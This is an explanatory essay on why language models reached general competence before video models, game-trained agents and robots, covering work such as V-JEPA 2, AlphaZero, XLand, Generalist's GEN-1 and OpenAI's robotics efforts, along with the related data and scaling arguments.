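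*VideoWorld* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turned about 10 million games of Go on a small 9-by-9 board into video. A network with 300 million weights learned to predict the next frame, and a small separate program read the move off the predicted picture. The network reached a level that the researchers rate as 5-dan, which is very strong for a human player, without written rules, rewards or searching ahead. At first it learned less efficiently than a network trained on plain records of moves, because showing a move in video takes many more tokens than writing it down. It learned much faster when the researchers added compact codes for the changes over the next few moves.

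The result shows that a network can learn strategy from pictures. It doesn't count against Levine because, unlike ordinary videos of people playing, every video recorded expert decisions with almost no visual detail to hide them. Some of the games came from KataGo, a very strong Go program, playing against itself. For the games between people, the researchers replaced the moves with the ones KataGo rated best. This suggests that whether a record contains good decisions that are easy to pick out matters more than whether it consists of words or pictures.

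Levine's account leaves out that many videos also record human thought, including lectures and repair guides, although much of that thought is in the speech, and a transcript takes far fewer tokens than the video. It also leaves out that text models have learned things no writer was trying to convey, such as a rough map of the world, so they must be learning something about the world as well as copying.

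### Predicting pixels or something more abstract

LeCun proposes that networks stop predicting all this detail. If a ball at the top of a ridge could roll either way, a network that has to produce a single picture keeps its average error low by drawing a blurred ball on both sides. A text network avoids this by giving a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame. Modern video generators produce sharp pictures by sampling one possible future, but they still have to generate details as small as individual leaves.

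LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. In V-JEPA 2, an encoder $E$ turns a video into lists of numbers that describe its contents. The training software hides parts of the video, and a predictor $P$ has to supply the numbers for the hidden parts instead of their pixels. Training reduces the error

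$$\left\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the video with parts hidden, $y$ is the complete video, $\Delta$ marks where the hidden parts are, and $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The encoder could cheat by giving every video the same numbers, which would make the error zero. To discourage this, the researchers use the slow copy to produce the targets and don't adjust the targets to make them easier to predict.

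A JEPA network helps to set its own targets, so a low error doesn't show that it has learned anything useful, and researchers need other tests to find out. In text prediction, the next token is fixed, so a lower loss always means that the model predicts the text better.

In one test, V-JEPA 2 had to predict from video of people cooking what they would do one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged across types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

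LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions, and video alone doesn't show a network what its actions would do. Assran and colleagues therefore trained a second predictor on under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including the arm's position at each moment. To choose a movement, this model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the results of many candidates and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. The researchers also adapted Cosmos to choose movements and compared the two models on a real arm.

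| Test | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Time to choose one movement | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reaching a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasping a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasping a box | 20% | 20% |
| Picking up a cup and placing it | 80% | 0% |
| Picking up a box and placing it | 50% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 10 trials. V-JEPA 2's own developers ran the comparison, and Cosmos was a new tool for robot control. V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many movements in each round, because its predictions take much less compute. The result is good evidence that abstract prediction makes planning faster, but weaker evidence that it gives a better understanding of objects. Both models needed pictures of the intermediate steps for the longer tasks.

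Some of the best results of 2026 come from combining the two approaches. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the changes over 33 frames into 256 symbols, the number of tokens that Henighan and colleagues used for a single frame. One network predicts the symbols, and a video generator turns them into pictures. On Physics-IQ Verified, a test of whether generated videos match real physical outcomes, PhiZero scored 41.2, compared with 39.5 for the best competitor and 26.5 for OpenAI's Sora 2. PhiZero's video generator scored 21.2 on its own.

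*VideoWorld 2* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. The original VideoWorld made errors in unfamiliar surroundings because it mixed up how things move with how they look. VideoWorld 2 leaves appearance to an existing video generator, so its own codes mainly represent movement. It can handle craft tasks that last about a minute.

### What video models can do now

Google's Veo 3, a video model that generates complete pictures, can do many tasks it was not specifically trained for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and asked for an eight-second video of the task being done. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored quantitatively. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, and show how things float or how a burrito is rolled.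 It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

The results in vision resemble those GPT-3 achieved in text five years earlier, and specialised systems usually still did better. On a standard measure of edge detection, for example, Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best specialised model scored 0.90. Veo 3's reasoning was uneven. It could complete visual analogies involving colour or size, but did worse than chance on those involving rotation or reflection. On a symmetry task, rewording the instruction changed its success rate by up to 64 percentage points.

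It is also unclear whether Veo 3 produced all the answers itself, because a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and that model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. The researchers checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry task from the picture alone. Gemini beat Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as characters but did worse than Veo 3 on larger ones, which suggests that working through a spatial problem in pictures can be an advantage.

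A model that produces only text can describe a shirt being folded, but a video model can show where the cloth will be at each moment. PhiZero can also copy a movement from one scene to another, and related systems such as Genie 3 generate worlds that a user can explore. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, wrote in an essay quoted by Fortune that such models learn how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured.

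The most capable of these systems still get much of their knowledge from text. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about a video only after its developers connected it to a language model. PhiZero's developers built the part that predicts what will happen from a model trained on images and text, which they chose partly for its common sense. Developers who already have a good language model have little reason to do without it, so this doesn't prove that video could never have produced general competence alone. But the models here that learned from video without text are much narrower. V-JEPA 2's encoder can recognise and predict movement, and OpenAI's Minecraft network can play Minecraft.

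## Why did games and simulated worlds not do it first?

Unlike a video, a game lets an agent act and see what its action changes. Games therefore appealed to researchers who thought intelligence had to come from acting in a world. DeepMind's founders expected that an intelligent machine would need experience, either in a robot's body or in a game-like simulation.

Researchers hoped that a single reward in a rich enough world would force an agent to learn many skills, and *Reward is enough* later argued for this idea. Evolution is a loose precedent, since selection for reproduction alone produced people, but it took billions of years.

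Games were also convenient because they take few resources to run and many have a built-in score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) had already proposed using them to test an agent's general intelligence.

### What Universe tried to do

When OpenAI launched Universe in 2016, agents usually started each task from scratch and needed tens of millions of random trials to learn it. OpenAI wanted Universe to advance reusable skills as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had advanced image recognition. Programs' error rate on ImageNet had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016.

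But existing software was hard to turn into training tasks. Only 100 of the 1,000 browser games in the first release came with a reward, and OpenAI had to build a separate network to read scores off the screen. An agent could learn Pong, a simple tennis game, in an hour and play it far better than people could at the same high speed. On some browser tasks, however, agents rarely earned a reward through trial and error, and the researchers got results by having them imitate recordings of people.

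Universe also gave agents access to web pages, which OpenAI called a treasure trove of information. But an agent saw a page as pixels, so it would have had to learn to read from rewards for tasks such as booking a flight. Eighteen months later, Alec Radford, who had helped connect games to Universe, was lead author on OpenAI's first GPT paper, which described a network that received words directly.

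### How AlphaZero learned from nothing

The simulation approach had its best results in board games. Go has around 250 possible moves at each turn and lasts around 150 turns, which gives about $10^{360}$ possible sequences of play. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that AlphaGo dealt with this by combining search with networks that recognise good moves and positions. It first learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players. Without search, the imitating network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an existing Go program. After more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, it won 85%.

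AlphaZero, published in 2018, did without the human games. It starts with random weights. Given a position, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a search program explores about 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has hardly tried. The share of continuations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what each move leads to. AlphaZero chooses moves this way for both sides until the game ends with a result $z$. Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training then reduces

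$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

The second term has the same form as the loss for text, with the move probabilities from the search in place of the next word. AlphaZero therefore gets a correction at every move, while plain trial and error would give it only one result per game.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time.

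Chess and Go suit this method unusually well. Their rules are short and exact, so the search explores only positions that could occur. Playing another game takes very little computation, and the rules settle who won. An agent that plays itself also always has an equally strong opponent, so the result stays uncertain and the agent can learn from it.

Video games were harder, because players see only part of the map and have to act continuously. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019 after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years. It could handle only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. That year DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game, and ranked above 99.8% of players. But AlphaStar had to start by imitating human games, because random play in StarCraft almost never leads to a sensible strategy.

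### Why the skill stayed in the game

DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The chess network takes in a position and outputs moves, so nobody can ask it about anything else.

The training method was much easier to reuse than the skill. A successor, MuZero, learned to plan without being given the rules and could also play Atari video games, but it still needed a game that would respond correctly to millions of its moves. According to Dean, when DeepMind applied these methods outside games, MuZero improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%, and versions for chip layout, sorting routines and other problems brought gains of 5% to 30%. These results are useful, but people first had to turn each problem into something like a game, with permitted moves and a score.

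For most human work, building the simulation is the difficult part. Suppose a developer wanted to train a lawyer the way DeepMind trained a chess player. The simulation would need statutes, past cases, clients who leave out embarrassing facts, and a judge who finds some arguments better than others. The statutes and cases are text. To write the judge, the developer would need a program that already understands legal argument, which is what the training was supposed to produce. Medicine has the same problem, since a simulated patient can have only the diseases and complaints that its programmers described. An agent learning conversation would also need somebody to talk to.

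Law also differs from chess in what there is to learn. Everything AlphaZero discovered follows from the rules of the game. But the number of witnesses a will needs is a convention that varies between countries, and an agent can learn it only from people or from what they have written.

The compression argument makes this limit more exact. If a program of $g$ bits generates a set of worlds from a random seed of $s$ bits, then storing the program and the seed compresses everything in those worlds to about $g + s$ bits. Because the seed is random, all the regularities come from the program. Go shows that working out the consequences of a very short program can take enormous skill, but those consequences don't include the law of wills unless somebody has written it into the program.

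Universe was meant to avoid this by using existing software and websites. That was a good idea, but much of the knowledge in them was in writing, and predicting the writing turned out to be a much more efficient way to learn it.

*DeepMind Results Raise Questions* summarises a Wired essay by Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, who suggested that deep RL was a dead end because it had made no progress towards general AI or practical goals such as self-driving cars. Marcus was largely right about the agents of that period, but the alternative he recommended, AI based on cognitive science, didn't produce general competence first either.

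David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" from closed problems, with one precisely defined reward, to open-ended reality. Most researchers then moved to systems trained on human data, because those systems could do many more things.

### Could agents invent the missing culture?

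People might not have to supply the content of a simulated world. Humans once had no law or medicine and invented both, so simulated agents might do the same if cooperation benefited them.

Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel tested the first step, language, in 2017. They placed agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent could move, direct its gaze and send abstract symbols to the others, with a small penalty for each symbol. All the agents shared one reward, so it helped to tell another agent where to go. The symbols had no assigned meanings, but during training the agents came to use a separate symbol for each colour and each type of action. They combined these into messages that the researchers could translate as "go to" followed by "green".

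This is a real, if tiny, language, created without any human text. But agents don't always develop one. In another 2017 study, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Satwik Kottur and colleagues had pairs of agents play a question-and-answer game. The agents usually settled on codes that worked but had no systematic parts. They developed a code more like language only after the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory.

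The larger difficulty is that agents would have to progress from goals like "go to green" to creating something like a legal system. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play amount to about 600 human lifetimes, while about a hundred billion people have lived, in a world with far more in it than Dota has. A simulation could leave out most of that and run much faster, but nobody knows how much of it was necessary. The agents' culture would also be about their own world, so their doctors, for example, would know how to treat simulated bodies but would still have to be taught about human ones.

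### Worlds made by programs, and then by models

DeepMind tried to overcome narrowness by generating tasks automatically. Its XLand program (2021) built three-dimensional playgrounds out of ramps, platforms and coloured shapes, and set goals such as holding a particular object or keeping another player in sight. Each final agent trained on 3.4 million tasks, in about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. On new tasks from the same generator, the agents earned some reward on all but a handful that people couldn't do either. They could also take part in hide and seek and capture the flag, which DeepMind had left out of the training.

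DeepMind's next agent, AdA (2023), trained in a version of XLand with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Some of the rules were hidden, such as which pairs of objects turned into a third when they touched, and the agent had to discover them by experiment. It had several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones. AdA solved unfamiliar tasks within a few minutes, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. GPT-3 had similarly learned tasks from examples in its input. So text isn't the only training material that can produce an agent able to learn new tasks quickly.

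XLand has far more tasks than the web has pages, but they all combine a fairly short list of shapes, colours and rules. An agent could master all $10^{40}$ without ever encountering a rent dispute or a fever. XLand's agents were general within XLand, a large advance on AlphaZero, but their competence was much narrower than what GPT-3 had shown a year before the first XLand results.

By 2025 DeepMind was using knowledge from outside the simulation. SIMA 2, an agent that plays many commercial video games through the screen, keyboard and mouse, is built on the company's language model Gemini. It learned from recordings and written descriptions of people playing. It can then practise in a new game without human examples, but Gemini sets the tasks and estimates how well the agent has done them. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA and was approaching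 human performance. Most of its understanding of an instruction such as "go to the house that looks like a ripe tomato" comes from Gemini, since playing games would not by itself teach a network the colour of a ripe tomato.

Genie 3, also from 2025, makes the worlds themselves. A user types a description, and the model generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it, for a few minutes at a time. In January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, a tool based on it, to some paying subscribers. DeepMind has tested SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds, so an agent can now practise in a place that no programmer designed. This partly solves the problem that simulations contain only what their makers put in. But Genie 3 learned how places look and behave from video, so recordings of the real world now supply what programmers once had to. Its worlds also allow only a limited range of actions and are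 poor at showing several characters interacting, which a simulated courtroom would need.

In Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview recorded at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AlphaZero's way of learning had worked in narrow domains and that games are much easier than the "messy real world". He wants to combine DeepMind's methods from games with large models trained on broad data, and is sure that such models will be a key component of any general AI.

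### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton accept that human data made AI general, but they argue that imitation alone can't take it much further. Human data doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found or drugs that nobody has discovered. A collection of text also stays the same as the model improves, while an agent that learns from its own actions meets harder problems as it gets better. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs.

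An imitator also inherits mistakes. An AI that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each set of ideas by making predictions and finding that some of them failed, which a system that only reads can't do for itself.

Silver and Sutton also answer the objection that real life provides no score to use as a reward. Developers now often reward a model when a human rater likes its answer. A rater who only reads a cake recipe has to guess how the cake will taste, and will reject a recipe that is better than it looks. Someone who eats the cake can judge the recipe by its result. Many other outcomes can be measured, from exam results to heart rates, and Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine these measurements into a reward suited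 to each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fit, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent could find bad ways to improve any of these numbers, so the user's own satisfaction would be used to correct the reward over time. The proposal is plausible for fitness, but it is harder to see how it would work for goals whose results take decades to appear.

Sutton went further in 2025, telling Patel in *Richard Sutton* that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, while intelligence requires learning what will happen. In ordinary use, the model gets no feedback on whether it has said the right thing, because it has no goal that would make one answer better than another. If the user's reply is unexpected, the model's weights don't change. An animal, by contrast, acts, observes the result and adjusts throughout its life. Sutton thinks that if we understood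 a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods based on human knowledge tend to work well at first and then lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. Language models use a lot of computing power, but they also take in more human knowledge than any earlier system. Sutton expects agents that learn from experience to overtake language models, and he thinks researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it.

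Predicting a laboratory report well includes predicting how the experiment turned out, so text blurs the line between what people say and what happens. Part of this criticism depends on that line being sharp. Sutton can fairly answer that other people ran the experiments and that the network never chooses one.

Patel's main reply was that imitation provides the early successes that RL needs. He pointed to models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad after RL. Sutton said mathematics was a special case, since a computer can work out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned by observation. That is a reasonable limit on the example, but it doesn't show that a language model is a bad place to start. Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but claimed that in practice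 it always has been.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that hunting and preparing a seal in the Arctic takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. Copying may be a small addition as a mechanism, but almost everything a lawyer or doctor knows came through it. Squirrels learn from experience all their lives without acquiring that kind of knowledge. Text gave networks the accumulated results of human learning without requiring them to learn as animals do first, which helps explain why they could discuss medicine before they could learn continuously.

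In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepted several of Sutton's criticisms but argued that imitation and RL work well together. He compared relying on imitation to using fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation into a dead end. He expects language models to reach general AI first and then to build successors that learn much as Sutton describes. Sutton has a stronger case on continual learning. Hassabis, who disagrees with him about the value of large models, told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet worked out how to make them keep learning after training.

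Both authors have since started companies. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the researchers it has hired worked with Silver on AlphaStar. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the company's investors Huang and Lin, describes a system with no pretraining and no imitation, which would rediscover language and science by acting in "a world built to teach it". This is a pure version of the 2010s bet, with much more computing power. The funding shows that investors find the idea credible, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

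Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it knows. If they are right, a simulated world built for training will leave out too much, and Silver's system will eventually have to learn in the real world, where it can't gain experience faster than real time.

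## Why did robots not do it first?

A robot in the real world encounters what simulations leave out, such as cloth that bunches up and people who move things, but only in real time. OpenAI worked on robots before it had a successful language model. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's robotics work, describes a 2016 research plan that included a robot that could do basic housework.

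### How people make robot data

A training example for a robot is usually a recording of somebody doing a task. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the network receives the camera images and the robot's state at one moment and predicts the next movement, for example as a set of joint angles. Training then reduces the difference between the predicted and recorded movements. This is very close to next-token prediction, and it also provides a correction at every step. Robotics therefore had a suitable method, but nobody had made the recordings.

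The traditional way to make demonstrations for robots is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel. Each hour of data takes an operator and a robot at least an hour to record, and only a fraction of it is usable. The Robot Report points out that operators can't feel what the robot is touching or judge depth well, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and a robot that imitates them learns to do the same.

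People can also record training data without a robot by using wearable devices. Generalist, an American robotics company, gives people "data hands", pincers that record small movements and video while the wearer works, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The wearer can feel the object and work at normal speed. Using only a camera is even cheaper. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that in May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. But a cleaner's hand differs from a robot's gripper, and such video has no action labels.

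Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, an announcement from another American robotics company, compares the main sources:

| Source | Similarity to the robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld or wearable grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Video from the worker's viewpoint | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

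Skild spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collecting data. Somebody has to check that the movements are precise, the task makes sense and the description is right.

Robots could also practise without a person, but their early attempts would almost never succeed, which is a common problem in RL. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finishing the task. With extra rewards for partial progress, such as picking up the hammer, it learned in 50 hours, though its grip was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used better technique. On a physical robot, someone would also have had to reset the nail after each attempt and repair whatever broke.

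Simulation works very well for walking. The robotics company Figure has generated years of simulated practice in a few hours, and its physical robot could then walk. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape where surfaces meet. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg notes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI produced 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 varied environments, and a real robot trained on it could put an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt tasks that involve cloth or rope, or fitting a peg into a hole.

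### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, a language model that also takes in pictures. The largest set of robot demonstrations reported by August 2025 held about one year of data, which people had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting an equally large robot dataset would take about 100,000 years.

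The first figure is easy to check for text. Someone who read 250 words a minute without ever stopping would get through

$$250 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 100{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ words.}$$

Thirteen trillion words is about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. So the figure is about right even without the images. The forecast is much less reliable, because it assumes the rate of collection stays the same. Three months later, Generalist reported a dataset about 30 times as large, which people had recorded with wearable devices instead of robots.

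Reading time also understates the work that went into the text. An hour of robot data takes somebody an hour to make, but text that takes an hour to read takes much longer to write. At 30 words a minute, the typing speed Kandpal and Raffel assumed, the same words would take over 800,000 years to write, and other people had already done that work.

A more serious problem is that a model may not learn as much from an hour of movement as from an hour of reading, or the reverse. A reader takes in about 19,000 tokens an hour, or roughly 56,000 bits at 3 bits each. There is no agreed figure for movement. A robot that receives 100 commands a second gets 360,000 an hour, but most are nearly the same as the one before, and folding a tenth towel adds little to what it learned from the first nine. Goldberg told 80,000 Hours that possible movements vastly outnumber possible sentences, since a sentence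 is a string of words from a list of perhaps 20,000. Robots may therefore need more data than language models, but the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how much a network has to learn, since language models can handle sentences they have never seen.

Hours can also be misleading because they don't measure how varied the data is. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from its own machines, compared with one year for the dataset in the comparison. But all of it comes from sorting parcels, so it is of little use to a robot that has to cook. The amount of data needed also depends on the learner. LeCun's four-year-old has been awake for less than two years in total and can already handle many objects.

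GPT-3 is a better comparison than the models of 2025 because the question is what came first. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 1,800 years, or 16 million hours, to read. As late as 2023, the largest robot datasets researchers used held a few tens of hours of data.

Money could have closed some of this gap. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. At the minimum wage of $3.85 an hour that Kandpal and Raffel used, that much work would cost about $3.4 billion. Adding quality control at Skild's ratio would bring the total to over $13 billion, excluding hardware. Large AI companies can raise such sums now, but in 2020 hardly anyone would have spent them on an unproven idea, and the text for GPT-3 was already online.

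### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's robotics team tried to avoid collecting data at all. In 2018 it presented Dactyl, a system that used a network trained in simulation to turn a block to a requested position in a humanlike robot hand. A year later the hand could manipulate a Rubik's Cube. To prepare the network for a real hand, the team kept changing the friction, the weights of objects and other physical conditions in the simulator, so that the real world would be one more variation. In the demonstration, 宋 recounts, researchers put a glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a toy giraffe, and it kept going despite making mistakes.

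The company closed the team in October 2020, according to *Bye Bye Bots*. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, disclosed the closure the next year in *What could make AI conscious?*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview. He said the company's methods worked extremely well where there was plenty of data, but robotics didn't have it. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data its robots generated. By 2021 he believed pretraining on something like next-word prediction gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and other techniques could follow.

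Zaremba thought robotics might advance in one of two ways: somebody might find a natural way to collect a lot of data, or powerful video models might give robots the starting point they lacked. But video needed orders of magnitude more computation than text, and a very large video model would be hard to run fast enough to control a robot. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to a field with several at once.

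He also said that a robotics company would probably have continued, and that he still believed in the team's approach. The company had tried both robots and text, and it closed the team because it wanted general AI as soon as possible and thought text was faster. The closure therefore doesn't show that the team's approach had failed.

### What the largest datasets bought

The first large shared collection was Open X-Embodiment, about 2,000 hours of recordings from 22 kinds of robot, which 21 institutions put together in 2023. In Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers, says that a robot with no Coke can in its own data could pick one up after training on other robots' data that included one. A robot could therefore learn from recordings of other kinds of robot, much as a language model can learn about a subject from many writers. Most of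 the recordings came from laboratories, so 50 people on three continents gathered a further set, DROID, in more realistic places, including students' homes. One of Pertsch's colleagues spent much of the project driving robots around in rented vans.

Open datasets have grown slowly since then. In September 2026 the largest, ABC-130K, had 3,500 hours. Companies have collected far more. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects, and the company was adding 10,000 hours each week. By April 2026 it had over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need another 30 years to collect as many hours as it would take to read GPT-3's training text, though it says collection is accelerating.

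Generalist's *GEN-1* describes what the half million hours made possible. The pretraining data came from people with wearable devices and included no robots. For each task, the model then trained on about an hour of robot data, in which it had to learn the task and the robot's body together. The company compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
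|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took 34. When it bumped a washer out of position, it might put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand. Not every task reached a 99% success rate, and the developers note that some tasks would need a higher rate to be useful.

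Later models need less practice for each new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that a robot could learn a task from one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to the model's weights. It succeeded 59% of the time, averaged over ten tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Training on five minutes of data, with ten small weight updates, raised the average to 83%. As with GPT-3, the ability to learn from an example in the input appeared without any training designed to produce it. But the tasks were short and simple, and much less varied than GPT-3's.

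Skild's S1, from the same month, does attempt longer tasks. It watched one video of a person potting a plant and was doing the job itself five minutes after the recording. Skild also trained two versions on up to 100,000 hours of data, one that took instructions in words and one that took a video demonstration. On tasks that neither had trained on, the version with words succeeded at 9% of steps and the version with video at 66%. People stepped in after failures so that the robot could try every step. If it had to complete ten steps in a row without help, and each succeeded 66% of the time, it would finish about 2% of the time. The comparison still shows how hard it is to put a movement into words, since an instruction to flip a pancake includes little about how to move the wrist.

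Robotics does now have scaling laws. Generalist found that after further training on a given kind of task, the error in predicting the next movement follows

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the task. This has the same form as the law for GPT-3, with data in place of computation. Success rates on real robots rose with more pretraining too. The network has to be large enough, however. A model with a billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion kept learning. The company also found that variety and quality mattered more than the number of hours. Since the law gives prediction error and not success, it can't tell a developer how many hours would make a robot reliable at everything in a kitchen.

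### Starting from a network that has read the internet

Most robot developers start with a vision-language model and train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models in robotics, says that models of this kind form the core of the leading robot policies, the networks that choose a robot's movements. Developers start with a vision-language model because it has already learned from internet text and pictures what a tomato is and which objects belong in a fridge. A few thousand hours of recordings of robots handling towels and cups would not teach it that. The recordings then only have to teach it how to move.

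Generalist removed most of this start. Its *Beyond world models* says that about 99% of GEN-1's weights were trained from scratch on the company's own recordings, and calls vision-language training a "crutch" for a field that was short of data. GEN-1's results show that a robot can acquire reliable manual skills with very little help from internet text. They don't show how much the usual start would have helped, because that would require training GEN-1 both with and without it on the same recordings. They are also weak evidence about general competence, since half a million hours of handling objects could teach a model to fold boxes perfectly but wouldn't teach it to explain a rental contract.

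OpenAI provided evidence for the opposite strategy. It rebuilt its robotics team in 2024, and this time it collected data. By early 2026, about 100 people were working in three shifts at a laboratory in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company disbanded the team again in November and moved its researchers to other groups, as its general-purpose models were starting to run robots. OpenAI said that the change would speed up its work and that robots were still part of its long-term plans.

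A month earlier Nvidia had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading general model, on a set of robot tasks called RoboLab-120. It succeeded 74.8% of the time when set up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% when it generated its answers directly, compared with 51% for a specialised robot policy. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) notes that these tests took place in simulation. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) reports that GPT-6 succeeded only 10% of the time on a puzzle that required precise contact and control of force. A general model seems able to work out the next step in a task, which people often write down, but not how hard to press, which people rarely describe.

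### Will data be enough?

In May 2025 the main international robotics conference closed with a formal debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". The six speakers included Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). *Science Robotics* published the arguments that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). The speakers disagreed about the long-term influence of methods that train one large network on demonstrations to handle every step from camera input to motor commands.

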